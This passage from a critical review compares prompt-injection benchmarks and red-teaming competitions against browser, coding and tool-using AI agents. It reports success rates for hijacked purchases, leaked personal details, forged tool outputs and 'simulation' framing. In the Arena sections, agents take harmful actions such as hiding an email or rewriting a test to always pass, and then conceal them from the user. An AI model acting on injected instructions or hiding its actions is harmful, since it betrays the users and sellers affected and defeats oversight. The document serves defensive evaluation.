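Wang and colleagues conclude that current agents do not reliably resist any of the harms tested. That is true of the four agents as a group, but GPT-5 refused to post personal details in all 72 of its runs.

The high rates at the top of the table also need careful interpretation. In the template about buying another product, the user had told the agent it could choose an alternative if the reviews recommended one. An agent that buys the attacker's product is therefore following its user's instructions on the basis of a false review, as a careful human shopper might. Sending the order to a stranger's address is a much clearer failure, but both count equally towards the overall ASR.

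Attacks on users succeeded in about half the runs but disrupted the user's own task in fewer than a fifth. Checking that the purchase went through would therefore miss many successful attacks. Attacks on sellers succeeded slightly more often, in 57% to 60% of runs, and those sellers had no control over the agent.

### Distance from the user's aim

Wang and colleagues varied how far the injected task was from what the user wanted. When the attacker's product was in the same category as the user's, the ASR was 71% with BrowserUse and 79% with NanoBrowser. For a product in another category, it fell to 31% and 28%, respectively. When the injection asked for something other than a purchase, it fell to 6% with BrowserUse but stayed at 28% with NanoBrowser.

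VPI-Bench reached a similar result by changing the user's request instead of the injection. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted the attack in 97% of runs when the user asked it to reply to emails, but in only 17% when the user asked for a summary. Each request was run only 30 times, but a gap that large is very unlikely to be chance. An agent already writing replies only has to change what it sends, while one writing a summary has no reason to send anything.

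The freedom a user gives the agent also affects the ASR. In one shopping template, the ASR fell from 78% to 66% when Wang and colleagues removed the user's permission to complete purchases with the account's default details. It fell to 61% when they instead removed the wording that made the task sound urgent. This fits RedTeamCUA's finding that specific requests were safer than general ones.

### Consistency of the surrounding cues

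A review that urges the agent to cancel an order normally comes with a low rating. When Wang and colleagues gave the same review a high rating, the attack success rate fell from 56% to 19% for GPT-5 but stayed at 86% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-5 was apparently affected by the mismatch between the rating and the text, but this offers little protection because the attacker sets the rating and can make it match.

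In a small test of cues in pictures, the same team offered BrowserUse, running on GPT-5, three pack sizes of the same drink and added false signs of popularity to the picture of the least popular pack. Over 30 runs, the agent chose that pack 77% of the time, up from 10% with the original picture. When a low rating appeared beside the altered picture, the agent chose the pack 23% of the time. Wang and colleagues published no result for the original picture with ratings, so the effect of altering the picture when ratings are shown is uncertain.

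This was the only test in either benchmark that put the manipulation only in an image. The image contained a false claim about the product but no instruction to the agent, so the test is closer to deceptive advertising than to prompt injection. It still shows that changing an image can change what an agent buys, even if the text that a filter might read stays the same.

### The point at which the injection appears

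To test the effect of timing, Wang and colleagues started BrowserUse at four points in a shopping task. The ASR was 71% when the agent started on the shop's home page and 97% when it started at the injection. They attribute the difference to agents that failed before reaching the injected review. The experiment therefore measured how often agents reach the injection, and it gives no evidence that they become more cautious later in a task. Like the end-to-end tests in RedTeamCUA, it suggests that more reliable agents will encounter more injections.

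Cao and colleagues tested timing differently, by putting the malicious message first or last among the user's messages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more vulnerable to late injections and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to early ones.

### Separating the model, the harness and the page

StakeBench lets researchers change one component at a time. With NanoBrowser, replacing GPT-5 with Gemini 2.5 Flash raised the ASR by 27 percentage points. With BrowserUse, the same change raised the average ASR by less than one point, but the models differed widely depending on the attacker's goal. GPT-5 was more likely than Gemini to buy the attacker's preferred product, and Gemini was more likely to reveal personal details.

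The harness also had a large effect on some attacks. GPT-5 changed the delivery address in 17% of runs with NanoBrowser and 89% with BrowserUse. Two of the 13 templates, the address change and one of the extra-order templates, account for nearly all of the difference between the two harnesses' overall results with GPT-5. The differences on the other 11 almost cancel out.

StakeBench has a second page template that also tries to divert a delivery but gives a different reason. With BrowserUse, GPT-5 followed that version in 3% of runs, compared with 89% for the version in the table. Gemini followed both versions more than 80% of the time, so the wording mattered only for GPT-5.

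VPI-Bench's browser agents also ran on BrowserUse, and comparing their results with StakeBench's supports the same conclusion. On VPI-Bench's imitation of Amazon, GPT-5 completed 96% of attacks, all of which involved copying private data into a form. In StakeBench, it never posted the user's personal details in a review. The harness versions and the users' requests may have differed, so the page may not explain the whole gap. Still, a form that appears during a purchase can look like part of it, whereas a shopper would have no obvious reason to publish an address in a review. A single ASR for "GPT-5 with BrowserUse" would therefore mean very little without a description of the attacks.

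Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Matters*, made a broader comparison, with six harness configurations and seven models. They excluded failed attacks if the agent also failed at the same action when asked to do it directly, so that inability wasn't counted as safety. The ASR for prompt injection varied much more by harness than by model. It ranged from 8% in Skyvern 1.0 to 49% in SeeAct across all the models, and from 28% to 38% by model across all the harnesses.

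Some of that variation has little to do with injections. Wu and colleagues included control pages with no injected instruction, and SeeAct performed the unsafe action on 50% of them, about as often as on the pages with one. An agent might enter a credit card number while choosing a course because the form had a field for it. A harness that lets an agent fill in every field is unsafe even without an injection.

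Wu and colleagues also looked for design choices that helped stop attacks. Skyvern 1.0 keeps reminding its planner of the user's goal, and removing the reminder lowered the share of remaining attacks stopped during planning from 71% to 54%. In Agent-E, another harness, one model could summarise a page's malicious instruction into a plan that the next model trusted. Giving the planner the user's original request raised the share stopped at that point from 19% to 44%.

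Reminders can still lose their effect during a run. The instruction to protect sensitive information stayed in place throughout one Skyvern 1.0 run, and the agent at first refused to enter a card number in a job application. It then did not detect that the form had gone through, kept submitting it, and eventually entered the number.

The evidence on screenshots is less clear. Harnesses that use screenshots stopped fewer than 20% of web-based attacks while reading the page, and Wu and colleagues note that these harnesses usually have no security filter for images. Agent-E, which extracts only the text and page elements relevant to the task, stopped 79%. But the text-only version of BrowserUse stopped just 19%, so reading only text is not enough to prevent most attacks. When Wu and colleagues turned off Agent-E's filtering in a smaller test, its rate fell only from 57% to 51%, so most of its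 advantage must come from something else.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since replaced all their models that appeared in VPI-Bench and StakeBench. In a small rerun of VPI-Bench's pop-up attacks on newer models, Saban found only one attempt in 30 cases. But in the open-source harnesses that Wu and colleagues tested, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1 did no better than the older GPT-4o. Prompt injection succeeded 36% of the time against both GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5, and 38% of the time against GPT-5.1. It succeeded less often against two commercial agents with their own harnesses, at 17% for the one running on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 14% for the one running on Gemini 3.7 Flash.

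## The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena: 272,000 attempts on 13 models

RedTeamCUA, VPI-Bench and StakeBench test injections that researchers wrote in advance. A real attacker can look at what the agent did, change the wording and try again. In late 2025, the security company Gray Swan invited the public to do this in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a three-week competition with $40,000 in prizes. Dziemian and colleagues published the results in March 2026. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, at least once against each model.

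Gray Swan held a broader competition earlier in 2025, which produced one policy violation for every 25 chats, according to *Current State of AI Agent Security* (Zou, 2025). That competition counted any breach of an agent's rules, such as leaking company data, whether or not the user could have noticed. In the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, most attacks also had to be hidden from the user.

Anthropic proposed the competition. Anthropic, OpenAI, Amazon, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) helped design the scenarios, so some companies helped test their own models. To guard against bias, the competition showed participants random aliases instead of the models' names.

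### What the attacker could see and change

Each of the 41 scenarios starts partway through a conversation. In the one with the fake marketing email, the assistant has already fetched the user's inbox. The participant writes part of that email, trying to make the assistant mark a message about a deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The model then gets one turn, in which it can make several tool calls before answering the user.

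The participant could first read the whole conversation, including the other emails, and knew which tool call to aim for and what its arguments should be. A real spammer would have to find out which tools the assistant has and how it identifies the deadline message. But the participant didn't see the full tool definitions and couldn't change anything outside the marketing email.

Dziemian and colleagues kept every harmful action close to the user's task. For example, marking a message as read is ordinary for an email assistant. In StakeBench, injections close to the user's aim succeeded much more often than more distant ones, so this choice probably raised the success rates.

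The scenarios cover three settings. "Tool use" here means agents that call named tools, such as those for a mailbox or shop, without operating a screen.

| Setting | Scenarios | Where the injection sat | Example of the attacker's aim | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 18 | A field in a tool's result, such as a message or review | Post a one-star review instead of the five-star review the user wanted | 4.82% |
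| Computer use | 8 | A sidebar, advertisement or note on a web page | Buy three packs of coffee instead of one | 3.13% |
| Coding | 15 | A comment, configuration file, project document or pull request | Rewrite a test so that it always passes | 2.51% |

These success rates, like the rates by model below, are attempt-level. They leave out four pilot scenarios.

### A harmful action and an innocent reply

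In 32 of the 41 scenarios, an attack had to pass two checks. First, a program compared the agent's tool calls, commands or clicks with the harmful action. Then a language model, which couldn't see the injection, scored the agent's final turn from 0 to 10 on one to three criteria. One criterion was always that the reply gave no sign of the injection or the harmful action. Seven scenarios used only the first check, and two used only the second.

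In the email scenario, the attack fails if the assistant tells the user that an email asked it to hide something, even though the deadline message is still marked as read.

In some scenarios, an attack counts as successful only if the agent does more than stay silent about it. In one coding scenario, the agent must run a destructive command and also describe it as routine maintenance. If the agent runs the command but reports it neutrally, the attack counts as failed, although the damage is the same.

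Dziemian and colleagues chose this standard because users mostly see only the final reply. Many products also show a history of tool calls, and some show the model's written reasoning, but both are usually too long and complex for people to check.

The pass rates for the two checks make it possible to estimate how often each model took the harmful action at all.

| Model | Took the harmful action | Reply also passed, when it did | ASR |
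|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | about 16% | 53% | 8.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | about 3% | 42% | 1.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | about 3% | 37% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | about 2% | 24% | 0.5% |

For the Claude models, the first column is the ASR divided by the second column. The result is approximate, partly because nine scenarios used only one check.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's attack success rate was 17 times that of Opus 4.5, but it took the harmful action only about eight times as often. The rest of the gap comes from what the models told the user afterwards. An honest report helps if the user can still undo the action, such as marking an email as read, but not if a file has already been leaked.

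The true rates of harmful action may be higher. Participants chose which attempts to send for judging, and they had little reason to send one in which the agent had told the user everything.

Models that are harder to mislead are not always more likely to tell the user when they have taken a harmful action. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite was more robust overall than its Nova 1 Premier, but when it took the harmful action, its reply concealed the action slightly more often (38% against 33%).

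### Chats, submissions and scenarios

Participants could try an injection, watch the agent's response and revise the wording before asking for a verdict. Dziemian and colleagues call each try a "chat" and each request for a verdict a "submission". There were 271,588 chats and 67,634 submissions, about four chats per submission.

The 8,648 successes are 3.2% of chats but 12.8% of submissions. The share of submissions is higher because participants had already dropped most of the attempts that visibly failed. The published ASR is based on chats, which better measures how often a single attempt works, but it counts every unsubmitted chat as a failure, including any that would have passed.

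Neither percentage measures how often a finished attack works, because most chats were attempts to find one. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models those attacks had broken, at least half worked again. An attacker who has found a working injection will keep using it.

Gray Swan's summary, *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026), argues that even a 0.5% success rate is a serious risk because agents may process thousands of outside inputs a day. But 0.5% is the share of attacks that succeed, and most of those inputs contain no attack. The number of successes would depend on how many attackers target the agent and how good their injections are. Gray Swan also sells testing and monitoring for agents, so it has a commercial interest in presenting the risk as serious.

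Success rates are much higher when counted by scenario. Participants broke Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios (35%), although only 0.5% of attempts against it succeeded. They broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37, and DeepSeek V3.1 in all 29 that didn't require reading images.

Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts, or roughly 320 per scenario on average. If participants had spread their attempts evenly and each attempt had the same independent 0.5% chance of success, they would have broken about 80% of the scenarios. They broke less than half that share, which suggests its weaknesses were concentrated in certain situations. RedTeamCUA found a similar pattern when it repeated attacks, as some worked every time and others never did.

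Successes accumulated at a fairly steady rate for every model, and Dziemian concludes that more effort always produced more of them. This doesn't mean every scenario would eventually be broken. The researchers removed only exact duplicates, so a slightly reworded attack on an already broken scenario counted as a new success. Opus 4.5 still had 24 unbroken scenarios at the end.

### Differences between models and settings

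Attacks succeeded notably less often against the Claude and GPT models than against the other families. Meta SecAlign was specifically trained to resist injections, but it was still more vulnerable than the strongest general-purpose models.

The averages by setting hide large differences between models. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an ASR of 16.2% in computer use, nearly double its 8.9% in tool use. Opus 4.5 was also weaker in computer use, at 1.1% compared with 0.6% in tool use. Dziemian and colleagues describe Opus 4.5 as the only model for which tool use was not the weakest setting, but their figures show that this was also true of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

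The computer-use average is also based on fewer models. DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2 and Meta SecAlign weren't tested in those scenarios because they can't read images. All three belong to the more vulnerable group, so including models like them might have raised the average.

Dziemian and colleagues suggest that coding had the lowest rate because they built its scenarios from records of real coding sessions, which may resemble what the models saw in safety training. In some of the tool-use scenarios, a language model invented the tools' results. If they are right, part of the difference between settings comes from how realistic the tests were.

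The published margins of error are narrow, at 2.96% to 3.31% for computer use, but they only reflect the large number of attempts. The arena had only eight computer-use scenarios, and a different eight could have given a very different rate, so the results don't establish that a computer-use agent is safer than an email assistant.

### Attacks that worked on other models

After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues tested whether attacks that had worked on one model would also work on others. They took up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, 2,679 in all. They ran these on the 13 original models, Google's newer Gemini 3 Pro, and a version of Kimi K2 that doesn't reason before it answers. They ran only 2,449 of the attacks on models that can't read images.

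Attack success rates on the full set ranged from 2.5% for Opus 4.5 to 53% for Alibaba's Qwen3 VL 235B. They were much higher than in the competition because every attack in the set had already worked at least once. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest attack success rate in the competition, but its 45% rate here was slightly lower than those of Qwen3 VL and Nova 1 Premier. Gemini 3 Pro's rate was 16%, a large improvement over Gemini 2.5 Pro.

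The results depended heavily on which model an attack had first broken.

| Attacks that first broke | Number of attacks | Success on Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | at least 50% when rerun | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | more than 10% | 12–69% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 or Grok 4 | 454 | 1–5% | more than 10% on each |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 276 | 0% | 1% on Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

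Attacks found on other models succeeded against Opus 4.5 at most about 1.7% of the time. The 2.5% rate for Opus 4.5 is higher because it also counts attacks first found on Opus 4.5 itself, which account for at least 22 of the roughly 67 successes.

Dziemian and colleagues think attacks on the most robust models exploit basic weaknesses in how language models follow instructions, while attacks on weaker models often rely on simpler tricks. A more mundane explanation is that an attack that gets past a well-defended model is probably just a better attack, so it should work on less robust models too.

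The choice of scenarios may also have contributed, because the 44 attacks on Opus 4.5 come only from scenarios in which someone broke it, and those may be easier to attack on any model. Participants could also adapt what worked on one model for the next, so some attacks may already have been tuned to several models.

Whatever causes this asymmetry, a developer who tests a strong model only with attacks found on weak ones may get an encouraging result that a skilled attacker could quickly overturn. The public sample consists of 95 attacks on Qwen3 VL, chosen because they worked on none of the closed models. This makes the sample safer to publish but a poor test of those models. The companies received the attacks on their own models and on open ones, while the UK and US institutes received the full data.

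### Families of attack

Dziemian and colleagues used language models to sort the attempts into 27 strategies. Some injections imitated messages the model normally trusts, some forged a tool's output or an error report, and others appealed to authority or urgency. Each strategy's success rate fell between 1.6% and 4.3%, and 24 of the 27 succeeded at least 3.0% of the time. Success depended far more on the model than on the strategy. The rates for each strategy are rough because attempts combined four strategies on average and one prolific participant could shift a strategy's result.

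A few attack templates worked widely with only small changes. The most successful one presented the situation as a simulation and succeeded at least once in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. All 63 successful versions came from one participant. The analysis covered only successful attacks, so it shows how widely the template could work but not how reliably. Dziemian and colleagues take its reach as evidence that the models share a weakness, and they call for defences built into the system around the model.

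### Capability and robustness

Dziemian and colleagues compared each model's ASR with its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, to see whether more capable models were harder to break. Models with higher scores tended to have lower ASRs, but the correlation was weak (*r* = −0.31). Differences in GPQA scores account for only about a tenth of the variation in ASR (*r*² ≈ 0.10).

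The result was also not statistically significant (*p* = 0.3). If there were no relationship, a correlation at least this strong would appear about 30% of the time. With only 13 models, *r* would have to be above about 0.55 or below about -0.55 to reach the usual 5% threshold, so the study could easily have missed a moderate link. The models also aren't independent, since three are Claude models, two are versions of GPT-5 and two are Nova models.

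Capability tracked robustness in some comparisons but not in others. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on GPQA Diamond, but their attack success rates were 8.5% and 4.8%. Within the Claude family, the attack success rate fell from Haiku 4.5 to Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5, and the more capable of the two Nova models was also more robust. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that the model family and its training matter more than general capability.

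Dziemian sums this up as "Smarter ≠ safer", a fair warning against choosing an agent by its benchmark scores. However, the data don't show that smarter models are less safe.

In RedTeamCUA, greater skill sometimes raised the ASR because weaker agents had been failing to finish attacks. Agents had less opportunity to fail that way in the Arena, because each attempt began with the injection already in the conversation and the harmful action had to fit into a single turn. The Arena therefore comes closer to measuring whether a model will follow an injection than whether it can complete a long attack. GPQA Diamond tests scientific knowledge and reasoning, not the ability to operate a computer.

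### How the conditions affected the rates

Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are in a single turn, because real attackers would know much less about the conversation and the tools. They also asked companies to switch off any classifiers or filters that normally protect their models, which further favoured the attacker.

Other conditions made attacks harder. Participants couldn't build up an attack over several turns, and most successes required a misleading reply as well as a harmful action. The ASR also includes all participants' failed experiments. A determined attacker with a tested injection could do better than these rates suggest, so calling them an upper bound is too strong.

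Ten of the 13 models ran with thinking switched off, so they didn't reason at length before acting. Dziemian and colleagues did this to be fair to models without that ability, but many people use agents with thinking on. In the transfer tests, 30% of attacks worked on the thinking version of Kimi K2 and 35% on the non-thinking version. This is only one comparison, but it fits the RedTeamCUA tests, in which Opus 4.6 identified half the injections while reasoning about what to do. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest ASR even with thinking on.

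The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity, or roughly 4,800 chats each, compared with about 80 each for everyone else. The rates therefore mostly reflect the skills and habits of a few dozen people. Participants could also switch freely between models and scenarios.

The models' ranking is more dependable than the exact percentages. Most models had between 130 and 160 attackers, and Dziemian and colleagues found no clear relationship between a model's number of attackers and its ASR. The ranking also stayed largely stable as attempts accumulated. GPT-5.1 is harder to place because it was tested only in the second of the two main rounds.

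### What the US and UK institutes concluded

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) helped with the analysis methods. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* emphasises that participants broke every model, but also that the models differed sharply in robustness and that more capable models weren't consistently more robust. It concludes that comparative tests can help users judge the risks of different models. It also notes that attacks that worked on robust models were especially likely to work on weaker ones, but not the reverse.

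CAISI argues that security tests have to keep changing because real attackers change their methods. It plans to use the competition data to improve its measurements. UK AISI co-sponsored the competition, and some of its researchers co-wrote the paper and share its conclusion that training models to resist injections is not enough without defences in the surrounding system.

### Later rounds

Gray Swan has continued the competition. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from Reflection AI, a developer of open models, lists further rounds in early 2026 and in April, June, July and August. Anthropic has compared successive Claude models on a later benchmark with 28 scenarios that builds on the competition.

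In October 2026, Gray Swan opened a larger contest, Indirect Prompt Injection Black, with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. It targets agents running in the harnesses that companies use in real products, which makes it more realistic than the first Arena. In *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026), Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, says that models have become substantially more robust and that attacks on agents now take more technical skill, so fewer people are able and willing to attempt them. Lower success rates in later rounds could therefore partly reflect a change in who takes part.

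Models still differ widely in how often attacks on them succeed. In a challenge with 24 models held from November 16 to 27, 2026, success rates ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, according to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The challenge may have included attacks other than indirect injection, so these figures can't be compared directly with the first Arena's.

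The gap between success rates per attempt and per scenario has also persisted. Gray Swan tested Reflection's Beam model with an automated attacker that had up to 200 tries per scenario. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, individual tries rarely succeeded in four areas of testing, including indirect prompt injection, but a persistent search could still succeed in most scenarios.

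## Anthropic's system cards: successive Claude models under repeated attack

Anthropic publishes system cards with new Claude models, describing how it tested them. The cards give persistent attackers' success rates by attempt and by scenario, with safeguards on and off, for coding, computer use and browsing.

Fable and Mythos are two versions of Anthropic's most capable model, and Mythos has looser safeguards for vetted users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, reports how often injection attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in computer use, browsing and coding. Without safeguards against injection, attackers succeeded in 0.07% of attempts in computer use and 2.64% in browsing. In coding, one automated attacker succeeded in 9% of attempts and another in 57%. With safeguards on, the rates were 0.07% in computer use, zero in browsing, and 2% or 13%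 in coding, depending on the attacker.

Anthropic has since released Opus 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and, on November 9, Fable 5.2. On every prompt injection test in its *System Card* (2026), Opus 5.5 roughly matched or beat Opus 5. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* that Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's bigger models against adaptive attackers.

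### Probes, action classifiers and fallbacks

Anthropic places two checks around the model. A probe inspects what a tool returns, such as a web page or a command's output, and flags anything that looks like an injected instruction before the model acts on it. An action classifier inspects the model's proposed tool calls and blocks those that look dangerous. Auto mode, the default in Claude Code, combines the two. Anthropic argues that an attack would have to defeat both independently.

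The second check adds less if it misses the same attacks as the first. Suppose each misses 10% of attacks. If the misses are unrelated, 1% of attacks get past both, but if both miss the same attacks, 10% do. Some overlap seems likely, because an injection that resembles ordinary installation advice may not trigger the probe, and the command it leads to may look like part of the user's task.

Fable 5.1 also has classifiers meant to stop people from using it for cyberattacks or biological weapons. When one is triggered, an older model, usually Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, which Anthropic calls a fallback. In the September card, Anthropic left fallbacks on during its injection tests for the first time, because users of its products encounter them too. Many of the results for Fable 5.1 are therefore partly results for Opus 4.8.

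### Coding

The coding tests use Shade, an automated attacker built by Gray Swan. It combines search, ideas from human testers and reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for attacks that work. Gray Swan trains Shade against earlier Claude models in 40 scenarios, then runs it unchanged against the newest models in the same scenarios, with 200 attempts per scenario.

These conditions favor the attacker, since a real attacker wouldn't know the scenario in advance and making 200 tries would increase the chance of getting caught. But Shade hasn't trained against the model being tested, so a low success rate may partly mean that its methods didn't transfer.

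Gray Swan has also trained a stronger version of Shade, for longer and on more varied attacks. Anthropic considers its success rates far higher than should be expected in practice, but plans to use it as the main coding test from now on. The table gives the attempt-level ASR for models with thinking on, and the number of scenarios, out of 40, in which at least one attempt succeeded.

| Model | Earlier attacker | Earlier attacker, with probes | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with probes |
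|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% (31) | 2.05% (18) | 56.87% (38) | 12.80% (36) |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% (31) | 2.42% (20) | 86.87% (40) | 34.09% (39) |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% (27) | 0.39% (11) | 90.93% (40) | 18.21% (40) |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% (7) | 0.09% (5) | 19.47% (36) | 15.76% (35) |

The stronger attacker changed the models' ranking as well as their ASRs. Opus 5 had the second-lowest ASR against the earlier attacker but the highest against the stronger one, which succeeded nine times in ten. When Anthropic released Opus 5 in July, the company's Boris Cherny called it "our least prompt injectable model yet" (quoted in Willison, 2026). That was a fair summary of the tests Anthropic had at the time, which predated the better-trained attacker.

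Probes helped some models much more than others. Against the stronger attacker, they cut the ASR for Opus 5 by four-fifths and for Sonnet 5 by only a fifth. The attacks subtle enough to fool Sonnet 5 may also be the ones that probes tend to miss. Even with probes, the attacker succeeded against Opus 5 at least once in every scenario, though probes would make such an attacker work longer and perhaps get noticed.

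#### The effect of the fallback model

In tests of Fable 5.1 with the earlier attacker, Opus 4.8 handled 95% of the requests that received a valid response. Attacks succeeded on 9.77% of the requests Opus 4.8 handled and on none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. With the stronger attacker, Opus 4.8 handled about 64% of requests, and no attack succeeded on the 2,826 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The overall attack success rate was 56.87%, so the rate on requests Opus 4.8 handled was about 89% (56.87% divided by 64%).

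A safeguard against misuse made the agent easier to hijack because it passed the work to a model that was easier to mislead. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

No attack succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. If those requests were independent, its true ASR on requests like them is below about 0.1%, with 95% confidence. Its ASR could be higher if it answered every request, because the classifier didn't choose which ones to divert at random. It presumably diverted those that looked most like hacking, and some of those attacks might have worked on Fable 5.1 too. Shade had also trained on earlier Claude models, which may have included Opus 4.8.

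### Computer use and browsing

For computer use, Shade gets 200 tries at each of 14 scenarios, 2,800 in total. For the browser test, professional testers found attacks that worked on Claude Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then ran these against newer models in 110 environments, with ten tries at each. The agent always encounters the injection, and a program checks whether the attack succeeded.

The table again gives attempt-level ASR with thinking on, followed by the number of scenarios in which at least one try succeeded.

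| Model | Computer use | Computer use, with probes | Browser, no safeguards | Browser, auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 0.07% (2 of 14) | 0.07% (2 of 14) | 2.64% (10 of 110) | 0% (0 of 110) |
| Fable 5 | 2.50% (6 of 14) | 1.93% (5 of 14) | 6.04% (18 of 110) | 0.09% (1 of 110) |
| Opus 5 | 0.18% (1 of 14) | 0.18% (1 of 14) | 2.09% (7 of 110) | 0% (0 of 110) |
| Sonnet 5 | 2.25% (4 of 14) | 1.46% (4 of 14) | 0.28% (2 of 110) | 0% (0 of 110) |

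The lowest computer-use attack success rates are based on very few successes. Fable 5.1's 0.07% is two successes in 2,800 attempts, and Opus 5's 0.18% is five in 2,800, all in the same scenario. Anthropic treats the difference between the two models as noise.

Fallbacks also had a large effect in the browser test. Opus 4.8 took over in 11% of attempts on Fable 5.1, but those attempts account for 20 of the 29 successful attacks. About one in six attempts that fell back to Opus 4.8 succeeded, compared with about one in a hundred that Fable 5.1 handled alone.

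These results also make it hard to say whether more capable models are safer. Sonnet 5 is smaller than Fable 5.1, yet it had a lower ASR in the coding and browser tests. In the coding tests, though, none of Sonnet 5's requests fell back to an older model. In computer use, where fallbacks had little effect, Fable 5.1 did much better than Sonnet 5.

#### What a rate of zero can support

In the Opus 5 card, published in July, Anthropic reported that the browser ASR without safeguards had fallen from 31.5% for Opus 4.8 to 3.70% for Opus 5. With safeguards on, no attack succeeded in any of 129 scenarios. (Neither percentage corresponds to a whole number of 129 scenarios, so both were presumably calculated per attempt.) The Decoder's news report *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* took the zero as a sign that the problem might be over.

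The September figures show why that goes too far. None of the 1,100 attack attempts on Fable 5.1 got past auto mode. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate would very probably be below 0.3%. But the ten attempts in each environment tend to succeed or fail together, so it is safer to count environments. Zero successes in 110 environments is compatible with a weakness in up to about 2.7% of similar environments.

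More importantly, the testers had found their attacks on Opus 4.7, an older model, and hadn't adjusted them to get past auto mode. An attacker who could see what auto mode blocked and try again might do better. Anthropic warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give a false sense of security.

The figures without safeguards overstate the risk to users for a different reason. Anthropic ran the test in Claude Cowork, one of its agent products, where probes are always on, so no Cowork user would use the agent without them. Anthropic also checked every successful attack in the browser test by hand and found that all were in low-severity scenarios.

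### Thinking before acting

In July, Anthropic reported that the attack success rate for computer use had fallen from 7.14% for Opus 4.8 to 0.54% for Opus 5. Gray Swan later found an error in these tests. Claude 5 models could think even in runs labelled "without thinking", because the default setting had changed. The 0.54% therefore came from a model that could think, however the run was labelled. The September card has corrected figures, all measured per attempt and without probes.

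| Test | Opus 5, thinking | Opus 5, no thinking | Sonnet 5, thinking | Sonnet 5, no thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer use | 0.18% | 3.57% | 2.25% | 4.86% |
| Coding, earlier attacker | 2.68% | 3.61% | 0.3% | 0.15% |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 90.93% | 84.94% | 19.47% | 40.30% |

Turning thinking off makes Opus 5 about 20 times as vulnerable in computer use and shrinks its improvement on Opus 4.8 from a factor of 13 to a factor of two. This fits RedTeamCUA's finding that Opus 4.6 often recognised injections while reasoning about what to do.

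In coding, thinking halved Sonnet 5's ASR against the stronger attacker but slightly raised Opus 5's. Reasoning can help a model notice an injection, but it may also lead the model to justify following a plausible one. It isn't clear from the cards which happened here, and the two models may have reacted differently to the same attacks. Against the earlier attacker, Sonnet 5's rates of 0.3% and 0.15% differ by only about a dozen successes in 8,000 tries.

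### The Gray Swan benchmark

Anthropic's cards also compare Claude with other companies' models, using attacks that Gray Swan collects in its public competitions. Gray Swan removes duplicates, keeps attacks that worked on many models and runs them on new ones. The scenarios cover coding, tool use and computer use, and involve harm that is hard to undo, such as leaked data, deleted files or unwanted payments.

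The benchmark has changed during 2026. The version in the July card had 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. Anthropic reported how often an attacker would find a working injection within 15 tries at a scenario. The rate was 2.0% for Opus 5, 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It was 5.5% for Opus 4.8, according to The Decoder.

By September, Gray Swan's benchmark had 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. Fable 5.1 had the lowest attack success rate within 15 tries, at 1.0%, followed by Opus 5 at 4.8% and Fable 5 at 6.5%. The best model from another company was Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, at 9.2%, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%.

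Opus 5's rate rose from 2.0% to 4.8% between the two cards, although the model hadn't changed. The new scenarios and attacks were probably harder for it, and the September run also included fallbacks. Fable 5.1's rate of 1.0% is almost four-fifths lower than Opus 5's on the same version of the benchmark, but only half of Opus 5's July figure.

Most of the remaining risk for Fable 5.1 was in computer use, where the attack success rate within 15 tries was 4.1%, compared with 0.3% in coding and zero in tool use. Pogorelec reports that computer use was also the main reason Haiku 5.5 was less resistant than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on this benchmark.

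In Shade's tests, by contrast, Fable 5.1 was far more vulnerable in coding than in computer use. The two results probably differ because of the attackers. The benchmark replays injections that people wrote for many models, while Shade's coding attacks come from an attacker trained at length on the test scenarios. Neither result alone shows which setting is more dangerous for users.

#### Comparing Claude with its rivals

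Anthropic decides which results to publish, but some details of the comparison put Claude at a disadvantage. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without probes or action classifiers, while it tested other companies' models through their public services, which may include their own safeguards. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 was not tested on the computer-use scenarios, where Fable 5.1 did worst.

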